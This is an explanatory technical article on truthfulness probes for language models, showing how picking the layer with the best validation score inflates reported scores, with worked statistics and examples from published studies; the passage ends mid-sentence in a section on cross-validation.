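# Choosing which layer to probe by validation score, and what it does to claims that a probe detects truthfulness

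## Truthfulness probes and the ways their layer is chosen

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to predict whether a statement is true or an answer honest. Language models produce false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers often can't tell them apart from the text alone. If the internal numbers differ between true and false statements, a classifier trained on them could flag errors or lies that readers would miss. A model has dozens of layers from which to take these numbers, so researchers often train a probe at every layer, keep the one that scores best on labelled data, and report that score.

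### Hidden states and probes

Software first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and outputs new vectors of the same length. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, every hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

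Most truthfulness probes read the hidden state at the last token of a statement, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. At the first word of "Agadir is in Morocco", the model has not yet processed the country, so the hidden state there cannot reflect whether the sentence is true.

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, trained on hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. Its output, used as evidence of truth or honesty, is the truthfulness signal. Write $x$ for a hidden state and label each training statement $y=1$ if true and $y=0$ if false. Logistic regression, the commonest kind of probe, computes a probability

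$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ (one per number in the hidden state) and the offset $b$ so that the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. Usually a penalty on large weights goes with this, to discourage the probe from memorising its examples.

The other common probe needs no such fitting. It takes the average hidden state of the true statements, $\mu^+$, subtracts the average for the false ones, $\mu^-$, and scores a new statement by how far its hidden state lies along the difference:

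$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad \text{score}(x)=\theta^\top x.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe and give an argument for it. Suppose some second property also varies in the data, along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt its own direction to cancel the interference. That is good for classifying similar data, but the tilted direction is no longer the best guess at where the model represents truth. (If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the relation is exact: with unlimited data, logistic regression finds a direction proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$.)

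### Accuracy, AUROC and three kinds of data

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe labels correctly. It depends on a threshold, the score above which the user counts a statement as true. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, −0.3 and −1.2. Eight of the nine true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Accuracy is 5/6 with the threshold at 0 but 1/2 with the threshold at 3, while the AUROC stays the same. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC because raw mass-mean scores, unlike logistic regression scores, do not centre on zero, so no single threshold would compare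 the two fairly.

An early experiment shows how much accuracy and AUROC can differ. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on 6,084 true and false statements and tested them on 245 sentences generated by Facebook's OPT-6.7b. At the default threshold of 0.5, the layer 28 classifier was only 63.6% accurate, though its AUROC was 0.76, because the classifiers labeled too many sentences true. They used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining 70% was 71.3%.

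That experiment uses training, validation and test data. The training data, here 6,084 statements, are used to fit the probe. The validation data play no part in the fitting, but the researcher uses them to choose something, here the threshold. The test data are for measuring the finished probe, and a proper held-out test set has played no part in fitting the probe or choosing its settings. Azaria and Mitchell compared five layers on the test sentences, not on the validation data, and layer 28 performed best.

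### A layer sweep, step by step

A layer sweep trains and scores one probe at every candidate layer. For a 32-layer model it could go like this.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 short statements about cities, half of them true ("Agadir is in Morocco") and half false ("Agadir is in Peru"). The training set has 600 statements, and the validation and test sets have 200 each, with equal numbers of true and false statements in every set. Marks and Tegmark built a similar dataset from a list of world cities. They drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so that a probe could not raise its accuracy by learning that statements ending in "China" are mostly true.

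The model processes each statement once, and the hidden state of the statement's last token is saved at each of the 32 layers. "Agadir is in Morocco" becomes 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers. A logistic regression is fitted to the layer 1 vectors of the 600 training statements and then scores the 200 validation statements. The 100 true and 100 false validation statements form 10,000 true-false pairs, and layer 1's validation score is the share of pairs in which the true statement scores higher. The same procedure is repeated for layers 2 to 32.

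Probing every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 validation scores. In an invented but typical example, the score starts around 0.6, climbs steeply after layer 8, varies between 0.90 and 0.93 from layer 12 to layer 19, and drops to 0.86 at the last layer. Researchers pick layer 14 because it has the highest score, 0.93. In a real example, *DRIFT* (2026) trained a separate detector of wrong answers at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba. AUROC rose with small fluctuations to 0.877 around layer 20, then gradually declined.

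### Why one fixed layer will not do

The best layer to probe is usually past the early layers and often before the last. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers of all four models they tried. The usual explanation is that early layers process the surface of the text, the last layers prepare the next token, and meaning is most accessible in between. In *DePass* (2025), however, truth probes on several Llama and Qwen models kept improving with depth, often to above 90% accuracy in the middle-to-late layers.

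Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, report that the best layer is consistently an intermediate one but that its location varies substantially with the dataset and the model. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives figures for Qwen3 models of three sizes. In one of its two set-ups, the median best layer was 58% of the way up for trivia questions, 69% for school mathematics and 83% for medical exam questions. Marks and Tegmark observed that true and false statements separate at later layers when the statements are logically more complicated, such as two claims joined by "and", which might explain part of this variation.

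The best layer sometimes varies between models for no meaningful reason. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) swept the layers of four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and found the best layer at 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62. These differences are weak evidence for an effect of model size, because scores stay above 0.996 everywhere beyond the first 30% of layers. When scores are that close, a handful of statements can decide which layer ranks first.

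### The selection rules in use

The oldest rule in this literature is to **name a few layers in advance**. Azaria and Mitchell took five from each of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b: the middle layer, the last, and three in between. Their classifier was a small neural network where most later work uses a linear probe, but the problem of the layer is the same. They trained on five topics (cities, inventions, animals and the like), tested on a sixth, and rotated until each topic had served as the test. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

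| Layer | OPT-6.7b, unseen topics | LLaMA2-7b, unseen topics | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences (tuned threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2 | 83.0 | 65.0 |
| 20 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 65.9 |
| 24 | 68.9 | 76.2 | 69.9 |
| 28 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| 32 (last) | 64.5 | 71.1 | 70.5 |

The 71% to 83% accuracy reported in the abstract comes from this table. The two figures are the best of five layers for OPT and the best of five for LLaMA2, each picked on the same topics that supply the score. A layer picked this way is an oracle layer, one that nobody could have named before looking at the evaluation data. Azaria and Mitchell printed all five rows, so the choice is visible, and with so few candidates the harm is probably modest. They also argue that the differences between layers are consistent, because retraining three times from different starting weights hardly changed the accuracies. But every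 run used the same statements, so this doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on new ones. The third column suggests it might not, since the best layer for the same model moves from 20 to 28 on a new kind of sentence.

With a full sweep, the rule is to **take the layer with the highest validation score**. Bajwa and Poesio use cross-validated AUROC to pick the detection layer for probes of deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy on a version of Llama-3.1-8B. In cross-validation, different parts of the labelled data take turns as the validation set, and the scores are averaged. They rest their conclusions mainly on datasets of a different kind from the training data. That precaution matters because the rule can select a layer where the probe performs poorly. When *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared ten probes on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, the validation procedure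 picked layers 4 and 5 for two of them, and at those layers the probes were weak or near chance on most of the evaluations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) guards against this by ranking layers on their average AUROC across domains, so that a layer has to do well on data unlike its probe's own training set.

Some practitioners advise picking the layer with the best training loss, the error that the probe still makes on its own training examples, or using held-out data instead if there is enough. Held-out data is much better, because training loss can fall close to zero at every layer, whether or not the layer holds anything about truth. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable values, so with 600 training statements, some setting of those values will almost always separate any assignment of labels, even a random one. Azaria and Mitchell's results show a milder version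 of this effect. When they shuffled the true and false labels at random, their classifier still reached 62.5% accuracy on its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. Training loss does work as a coarse filter. *Telling FIBS* (2026) drops a layer only if its probe's loss stays at 0.6 or more, where constant guessing would give about 0.69, and all six layers of its final probes passed.

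A third family of rules chooses a layer without using a probe, by **measuring how far apart the two classes lie**. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compute two quantities at each layer: the between-class variance (how far the average true and average false hidden states are from each other) and the within-class variance (how much the statements scatter around their own class's average). They choose the layer where the ratio of the first to the second is highest. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, counting from zero, where all four of their probe types scored an AUROC of 1.0 on statements about animals. The same probes scored only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy of the model with random weights, so the probes were not creating the separation by themselves. For the older Llama-2-7B, the ratio had a clear peak on only one topic, Spanish–English translations, so it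 gave little basis for choosing a layer on the others. Ratios of this kind also do not always find the layer that classifies best. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that ranking layers by Cohen's d, a closely related measure, fails systematically.

Marks and Tegmark chose their layer by intervening in the model. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two solved examples, ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and a second prompt that replaced Chicago with Toronto, making the last statement true. They ran the Toronto prompt and saved every hidden state. Then they ran the Chicago prompt repeatedly, swapping in one saved hidden state at a time, at one token and one layer, and recorded how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three groups of hidden states produced large shifts. One was over the city's name and probably encoded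 the city. Another, near the output, encoded the answer. The third was over the end of the statement and its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark took this to be where the model stores whether the statement is true. They used the last layer in that group, layer 15. They chose it before training any probes, so no probe's score influenced the choice. However, the method only works if the model can classify the statements as true or false, and someone still has to identify the groups from a chart.

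Other proposals average several layers or use the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, a measure of their geometric complexity. Choosing the highest validation score remains the most direct rule, since it ranks layers by what the researcher wants, and the winning score can go straight into the results table. In the invented sweep above, the layer-14 probe put 93% of the validation pairs in the right order, but the table reports its score of 0.93 because it was the highest among 32 probes tested on the same pairs.

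## Why the best validation score among many layers is too high

In the invented sweep, the true score of the layer-14 probe is probably below the 0.93 in the results table, even if the researcher made no mistake in fitting or scoring any of the 32 probes. A probe's true score is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of new statements of the same kind. The argument that 0.93 is too high rests on three premises:

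1. Each layer's validation score is a noisy estimate of that layer's true score, because the validation set is finite.
2. The researcher picks the layer whose validation score is highest.
3. The researcher reports that same validation score as the probe's performance.

The top-scoring layer usually comes first partly because its probe is good and partly because the probe happened to do well on those 200 validation statements. That luck doesn't carry over to 200 new statements, so the score on them is lower on average.

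The bias arises only if all three premises hold. If the layer is fixed in advance, its score is noisy but doesn't have this bias. A researcher who sweeps every layer can also avoid the bias by reporting a score from data that wasn't used to choose the layer, as Bajwa and Poesio do with their evaluation sets.

### From noisy scores to a biased maximum

Write $s_\ell$ for the true score of the probe at layer $\ell$ and $V_\ell$ for its validation score. Treat the 32 probes as finished, so that the only thing left to chance is which statements end up in the validation set. If those statements are a random sample of the relevant kind, each score is right on average: $E[V_\ell]=s_\ell$. Let $b$ be the layer with the highest true score and $\hat\ell$ the layer with the highest validation score. Then

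$$E[V_{\hat\ell}]=E\big[\max_\ell V_\ell\big]\;\ge\; s_b\;\ge\;E[s_{\hat\ell}].$$

The highest of the 32 validation scores is always at least as high as layer $b$'s validation score, which averages $s_b$, so the expected maximum is at least $s_b$. No layer has a true score above $s_b$, so the chosen layer's expected true score, $E[s_{\hat\ell}]$, is at most $s_b$.

So the reported score is, on average, at least as high as the best layer's true score, which is at least as high as the true score of the layer the researcher uses. Equality holds only if layer $b$ comes first or ties on every possible validation set. In a particular sweep, however, the validation statements may be unusually hard for every layer, and the winner's score can then fall below its true score.

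The same argument applies outside probing. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) contains the same short proof for reinforcement learning, where a program often needs the value of the best available action and takes the highest of several noisy estimates. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) notes that the problem also arises when evaluating algorithms. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (Guan, 2018) covers the corresponding case for errors, where lower is better. Each model's validation error is unbiased, but the lowest one is too low on average.

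### Selection bias, selection loss and overfitting

Two quantities come out of the derivation. Selection bias, $E[V_{\hat\ell}-s_{\hat\ell}]$, is the average amount by which the winner's validation score exceeds its own true score. Selection loss, $s_b-s_{\hat\ell}$, is how much true performance the researcher gives up by picking a layer other than the best. A short rearrangement connects them:

$$\underbrace{E[V_{\hat\ell}]-E[s_{\hat\ell}]}_{\text{selection bias}}=\big(E[V_{\hat\ell}]-s_b\big)+\underbrace{\big(s_b-E[s_{\hat\ell}]\big)}_{\text{average selection loss}}.$$

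The bias is therefore never smaller than the average loss. Scoring the chosen layer on a fresh test set removes the bias but not the loss, because the probe still uses that layer even if another would have done better.

With only two candidate layers there are exact formulas. Suppose their true scores differ by $d$, and the difference between their validation scores varies around $d$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If the noise follows a normal distribution,

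$$\text{bias}=\tau\,\varphi(d/\tau),\qquad \text{average loss}=d\,\Phi(-d/\tau),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(-x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $-x$. Take $\tau$ to be 3 percentage points. That is roughly what 100 validation items give when, on about nine of them, one probe is right and the other wrong.

| True gap between the layers (points) | Chance of picking the worse layer | Selection bias (points) | Average selection loss (points) |
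|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no worse layer) | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 2% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bias is largest when the layers are equally good. A researcher can therefore be right that it hardly matters which of two layers to use and still report a score that is too high.

Choosing the layer with the best validation score biases that score upward, even if no probe overfits its training data. The researcher is in effect fitting one more parameter, the layer number, to the validation set. Ordinary overfitting, in which a probe's weights adapt to chance patterns in the training data, inflates the training score instead, and validation data reveal it.

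Choosing among 32 layers sets one parameter with 32 possible values, which can inflate a score much less than fitting the 4,097 adjustable values of a linear probe. Picking the best of 32 layers raises a worthless probe's score only moderately above chance. But with thousands of candidates and few examples, selection can inflate a score as much as overfitting does. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, part of a textbook on choosing input variables, describes a case with 2,000 to 7,000 gene measurements on fewer than 100 samples, where selection produced a cross-validated error of zero on scrambled labels.

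### Thirty-two layers with no signal

In the simplest case to calculate, no layer holds any information about truth. Every probe then has a true accuracy of 50%, and any higher score is luck.

Take a validation set of 100 statements, half of them true. Each probe is right on each statement with probability 1/2, so the standard error of its accuracy, the typical distance between the measured and the true value, is

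$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.05.$$

If the 32 layers' scores are independent, the best layer's accuracy averages $0.50+2.07\times0.05$, or about 60%, because the expected maximum of 32 independent standard normal variables is about 2.07. This looks like a modest truthfulness signal even though there is none.

A routine significance check would not catch this. A single worthless probe gets 60 or more out of 100 right only 2.8% of the time, but with 32 independent probes, the chance that at least one does so is about 60%. The usual 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 60% runs from about 50.4% to 69.6%, which just excludes chance, but that interval is meant for a probe chosen before anyone saw the scores.

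For AUROC the calculation is the same apart from the standard error. With $m$ true and $n$ false statements and a probe that carries no signal, it is

$$\sigma_{\text{AUROC}}=\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}},$$

which comes to about 0.058 for 50 statements of each kind. The best of 32 layers then averages about 0.62. Here are the results for other sizes (the column for correlated layers belongs to a complication that comes next):

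| Validation statements (half true) | Standard error of accuracy | Best accuracy, 32 independent layers | Best accuracy, layers correlated at 0.9 | Best AUROC, 32 independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 65% | 55% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 60% | 53% | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 57% | 52% | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 53% | 51% | 0.54 |

The excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of statements, so halving it takes four times as much labelled data. Guan shows that selection bias in general shrinks at this rate as long as the candidates split cleanly into a group that is practically tied for best and a group that is clearly worse. His simulations include a similar no-signal case with 30 models and 100 validation items. Each item's loss is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so every model's true error is 0. By the arithmetic above, the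 lowest of the 30 average errors should be near −0.2.

### Neighbouring layers share their luck

The least realistic assumption here is that the layers are independent. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a statement's hidden states at layers 14 and 15 are similar. The probes at the two layers are also trained on the same training statements and scored on the same validation statements, so they will tend to get the same ones wrong.

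Suppose that every pair of layers has the same correlation $r$ between their errors of measurement. One can then split each layer's luck into a part $C$ that all the layers share and a part $Z_\ell$ of its own:

$$V_\ell-s_\ell=\sigma\big(\sqrt{r}\,C+\sqrt{1-r}\,Z_\ell\big),$$

where $C$ and the $Z_\ell$ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part moves all 32 scores up or down together, so it has no influence on which layer wins, and it averages to zero. Only the layers' own luck feeds the bias. With equally good layers, the excess is therefore $\sqrt{1-r}$ times what it would be with independent ones.

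At $r=0.9$ that factor is about 0.32, and the 60% from 100 statements drops to about 53%. To put it more concretely, a correlation of 0.9 between two signal-free probes means that on only 5 statements in 100 is one of them right and the other wrong. Researchers can count such statements in their own data. If two probes have the same accuracy $p$, and exactly one of them is right on a share $q$ of the statements, then

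$$r=1-\frac{q}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Equal correlation is also a simplification, since layers 14 and 15 will have more in common than layers 3 and 30. If the 32 layers instead formed four blocks of eight, identical within a block and independent between blocks, there would be only four distinct candidates. The expected maximum would be 1.03 standard errors above chance, so the best layer would score about 55%. The best score in an actual sweep of signal-free layers is probably between 53% and 60%, but it's hard to be more exact without looking at the scores.

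Correlation makes the reported score less biased but not more precise. In the example with $r=0.9$, the shared part of the luck still has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, so the particular 100 statements in the validation set can make the whole curve of scores five points too high or too low.

There is also an upper limit that needs no assumption about how the layers correlate, how good each one is, or whether the noise is normal. For accuracy measured on $n$ independent statements with $L$ candidate layers,

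$$\text{selection bias}\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln L}{2n}}.$$

For 32 layers and 100 statements, this limit is about 13 points, not far above the 10 points for independent layers. Getting the limit below 1 point would require about 17,000 statements. If the layers are correlated at 0.9, however, the earlier calculation gives a bias of 1 point with only about 1,100 statements.

The limit does require the statements to be independent. If the validation set contains "Agadir is in Morocco" and "Agadir is in Peru", a probe that does well on one may tend to do well on the other. The effective number of independent statements is then smaller than the size of the set, so the standard error is larger than these formulas give. The calculations also assume that each layer's score is unbiased to begin with, which is false if the validation statements overlap with the training data or come from an easier source.

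### Peaks, plateaus and ceilings

Real sweeps usually find some signal, in which case the bias depends on how many layers are close to the best. Noise raises the winning layer's score by at most the largest amount it raises any of the 32 layers' scores, and by exactly that amount when all the layers are equally good. So, for a given amount of noise, the bias is largest when true performance is flat across layers.

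At the other extreme, one layer is clearly the best. Suppose its true accuracy is 9 points above every other layer's, and the difference between any two measured scores has a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the table for two layers. One other layer adds about 0.01 points of bias, and 31 other layers add at most about 0.4 points in total. The researcher will nearly always pick the best layer and report a nearly unbiased score for it.

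Published layer curves often look more like a plateau. Suppose that ten middle layers all have a true accuracy of 75%, the other layers are clearly worse, and the ten layers' validation scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.8. With 100 validation statements, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/100}$, or 0.043. The expected maximum of ten independent standard normal variables is 1.54, and the correlation multiplies it by $\sqrt{1-0.8}$, or 0.45. The expected excess is $0.043\times1.54\times0.45$, or about 3 points, so on average the researcher reports about 78% for a probe whose accuracy is 75%. The selection loss is zero because all ten layers have the same true accuracy.

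In the invented sweep from earlier, eight layers scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on the 200 validation statements. By a standard approximation, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of about 0.02. If the eight layers were equally good and their scores were correlated at 0.8, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 0.027. The gap in the example is 0.03, which is about what noise alone would produce, so the true score of the top layer is probably near 0.917 rather than 0.93. The sweep also gives very little reason to think that layer 14 is special.

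Guan estimates the bias from the validation data by splitting the items in half, picking the best candidate on one half, and measuring how much worse it does on the other. Guan then swaps the halves and averages the two drops. This average overstates the bias from choosing on the full validation set, because each choice used only half the items. Since the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, dividing the average by $\sqrt2$ corrects for that. The method can be applied without refitting any probe, using only a table of which items each probe got wrong. With very few items, the estimate is noisy.

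Choosing the best layer can inflate a near-perfect score only slightly. At a true accuracy of 99%, the reported score can be at most 1 point too high. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, every Gemma 3 layer beyond the first 30% scored above 0.996, so choosing the best of those layers over any other could have added no more than 0.004. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes the same situation for probes of social bias in two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On an easy set of examples, AUROC was about 1 at every depth, so the choice of layer was nearly irrelevant.

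Even when picking the best layer raises the accuracy score only slightly, it can make the failure rate look much lower than it is. If ten independent layers each have a true accuracy of 99% and are tested on 100 statements, there is about a 99% chance that at least one makes no mistakes. The reported error rate would then be zero, although the true rate is 1%. At that rate, running the probe on a million answers would produce about 10,000 mistakes.

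*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* found that the best layer beat the last one by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUROC on its harder examples. Such comparisons favour the best layer because it is picked for having the highest score. Both models have 12 layers. If all 12 were equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.8, a correlation of 0.9 and 150 test items in each class, the best would still beat the last by about 1.3 points on average. A gain of 6 points is well beyond that, but a gain of 0.9 might come from selection alone. Similarly, in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain recordings, some apparent advantages of middle layers over the output vanished when the layer was chosen on validation data instead of test data.

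### Every further choice adds candidates

Researchers rarely vary only the layer. They also choose which token's hidden state to read, which component of the layer to take it from, what kind of classifier to train and how strongly to penalise large weights. If they use the validation score to make these choices too, every combination is a candidate, so there can be many times more candidates than layers.

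*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), for example, tried three token positions (the last token of the answer, the token just before the exact answer, and the last token of the exact answer) and took activations from two places in each layer. In a 32-layer model, that makes 192 combinations. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which is about predicting story events rather than truth, used validation data to choose among five penalty strengths for each probe and then to choose the layer. With 32 layers, that would make 160 candidates.

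Fortunately, the excess grows slowly with the count. For independent candidates it rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm:

| Independent candidates | Expected maximum (standard errors) | Best accuracy with no signal, 100 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 58% |
| 32 | 2.07 | 60% |
| 192 | 2.73 | 64% |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 66% |

Going from 32 candidates to 192 adds less bias than going from 5 to 32. The extra candidates also add less than the table implies because many are nearly identical. For example, two penalty strengths at the same layer often give almost the same probe. If the results are similar under every combination, as they were in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, then no conclusion depends on having picked a lucky combination.

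The last row of the table corresponds to a well-known method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which aims to make language models answer more truthfully by shifting some of their internal numbers while they generate text. To choose which numbers to shift, Li, Patel and colleagues probed attention heads, the components within each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Their main model, LLaMA-7B, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they trained 1,024 probes, one per head.

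The labels came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Li and colleagues turned it into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each marked true or false. They used four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest, about 1,184, to rank the heads by validation accuracy. The best head, head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

If no head carried any signal, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the best of 1,024 independent heads would reach about 55% by luck. That figure assumes the 50% baseline that Li and colleagues give. The classes are uneven, however, with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a probe that always answered "false" would be right about 56% of the time. From that baseline, the best head with no signal might reach 61%. The measured 83.3% is far above either figure, so selection did not create this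 signal.

Choosing the best of 1,024 heads by validation score may have slightly exaggerated that head's accuracy of about 83%. The standard error near 83% is about 1.1 points. In the extreme case where all the heads were equally good and independent, the reported score would be about 3.5 points too high. But many heads in each layer were no better than chance, and only a small portion stood out. If ten or twenty heads were good enough to have come first, the excess would be at most about 2 points, and the best head's true accuracy would be 81% or 82%. The standard error is probably somewhat larger than this calculation assumes, because several answers can belong to the same question. Li and colleagues also trained one probe on all the heads together, which avoids choosing a head, and it reached 84.4%. That is reassuring, but this probe had far more inputs, so it isn't a direct check on the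 single head.

For the intervention itself, selection loss matters more than selection bias. Li and colleagues shifted the 48 highest-ranked heads and measured how truthful the model's answers became. They ranked the heads using only one half of the questions, tested the intervention on the other half, and then swapped the halves, so a head's lucky validation score doesn't enter the final result. A lucky head can still take the place of a better one and weaken the intervention. This risk is greatest in their experiments with little data, where they used 5% of the questions, or about 300 pairs, for validation. With that few pairs and balanced classes, the best of 1,024 heads with no information about truthfulness would score about 59%.

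Two other settings, the number of heads and the strength of the shift, came from trials on 81 of the questions. The two test halves together cover all of TruthfulQA, so those 81 questions also seem to count in the final score. They are a tenth of the total, so the effect is presumably small.

Later work added still more options to the same search. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that takes several tokens as input, aiming to choose better heads by making the probes more accurate. More accurate probes may well lead to a better choice, but someone who compares several kinds of probe on one validation set and keeps the one with the highest top score is choosing from every combination of head and probe type.

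One of the most cited findings about truthfulness probes came from a search over both tokens and layers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. They probed every layer at many token positions, from the end of the question to the last generated token. The signal was strongest at the tokens containing the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

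For each token position, they chose the layer by its score on a validation set, a fifth of the training data, and then reported the AUROC on a separate test set. The larger datasets had about 2,000 validation items and 10,000 test items. Two datasets were much smaller. Winobias, a set of questions about whom a pronoun refers to, left about 300 validation items, and a set of arithmetic problems left about 400. With so few items, the choice of layer may be far from ideal, but this selection loss lowers the test score rather than inflating it.

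On Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe at the last token of the exact answer scored as follows against the best of the three conventional positions (the last generated token, the one before it, and the end of the question):

| Dataset | Best conventional position | Last token of the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Winobias | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Math | 0.74 | 0.92 |

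Gains of 7 to 18 points are too large to come from trying a few positions. Orgad and colleagues compared four positions in and around the answer and reported the one that performed well overall in their main table, apparently choosing it from the test results. But they used the same position for every dataset, even where the next token scored slightly higher, so luck could have added little. The number of layers they tried also makes little difference. Wang and colleagues say the search covered every fifth layer, which would make seven, while Orgad and colleagues say they probed every layer. The expected maximum is 1.35 standard errors above the mean for seven independent candidates and 2.07 for 32, but the table reports scores on a separate test set, which don't include this excess.

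Orgad and colleagues made a less obvious choice when they tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. They scored each probe by $\max(\text{AUROC},\,1-\text{AUROC})$ to allow for a signal that points the opposite way in the new data. This score uses the evaluation data to pick the better of the probe and its reverse. A probe with no signal would then average 0.8 standard errors above 0.5, or about 0.52 on a test set the size of the arithmetic one (650 problems) with even classes. This bias doesn't undermine their conclusion that the probes mostly fail to transfer, because it makes transfer look slightly better than it is.

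Comparing methods by their best validation scores can favor the method with more candidates. Guan gives the example of method A, with one setting to tune, and method B, with five. The best version of A has a validation error of 0.10 and the best version of B has 0.06. B may not be better, because its larger search had more chances to produce a low error by luck. The same problem arises when a paper compares a probe swept over 32 layers and several token positions with a baseline that has no layer to choose.

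Taking the best layer's score can also bias comparisons between models. In preliminary runs, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models store the spelling of words, probed every fourth layer and took the highest score, so deeper models had more layers to choose from. At that spacing, a 32-layer model has 8 candidates and an 80-layer model has 20. With 100 test items, independent layers and no signal in either model, the deeper one would score about 2 points higher on average. The study switched to twelve evenly spaced layers in every model and compared the peak score with the score of a layer chosen on other data. The difference was between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task, and on most tasks it was, if anything, smaller in the deeper models.

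## Cross-validation, and why choosing and scoring need separate loops

Labelled statements are often scarce, and a single split makes poor use of them. The invented sweep uses only 200 of its 1,000 statements to compare layers. Cross-validation uses every statement for both training and scoring, in different rounds.

To run k-fold cross-validation, a researcher randomly divides the data into k parts of about equal size (the folds), trains a probe on all but one of them, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The average of the k scores is the cross-validated score. When the score is AUROC, some researchers instead pool the outputs for all the left-out items and compute it once, which makes sense only if the k probes' outputs are on a similar scale.

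Suppose the researcher sets the 200 test statements aside and runs five-fold cross-validation on the other 800. Each probe trains on 640 statements and scores the other 160, so all 800 count towards each layer's score. If a layer's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error of its score is 3.1 points with 200 validation statements and about 1.5 points with 800, though the real gain is somewhat smaller because the errors in different folds are correlated. Cross-validation helps most when there are few labels. With 100 labelled statements, holding out a fifth leaves 20 for validation, and the best score among 32 independent layers with no signal would average about 73%. Five-fold cross-validation scores all 100 statements, which lowers that average to about 60%.

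Less noise also makes the choice of layer more consistent. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, trained classifiers on a fixed set of 256 simulated examples and used validation error to choose two settings, repeating the choice with 100 different validation sets. When each validation set had 64 examples, the chosen settings varied widely, and some gave classifiers that badly underfitted or overfitted the data. When each had 256, the chosen settings were much closer to the best ones.

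Cross-validated scores tend to underestimate performance slightly, because each probe trains on only part of the data. This does little harm to the choice of layer. As Cawley and Talbot point out, a score used for selection only has to be highest for the best candidate, so low variance can matter more than being right on average.

### The highest cross-validated score is still too high

In flat cross-validation, the researcher computes a cross-validated score for every layer, picks the layer with the highest score, and reports that score. The reported score is subject to selection bias because the researcher used all 800 statements to choose the layer. Scoring each probe on statements outside its training folds protects against overfitting of the probe's weights, but it doesn't remove this selection bias.

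Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a quick way to see this. Suppose $L$ candidates are equally good, and each one's score is as likely to be above its true value as below. If the scores are independent, the chance that the highest exceeds the true value is

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^L,$$

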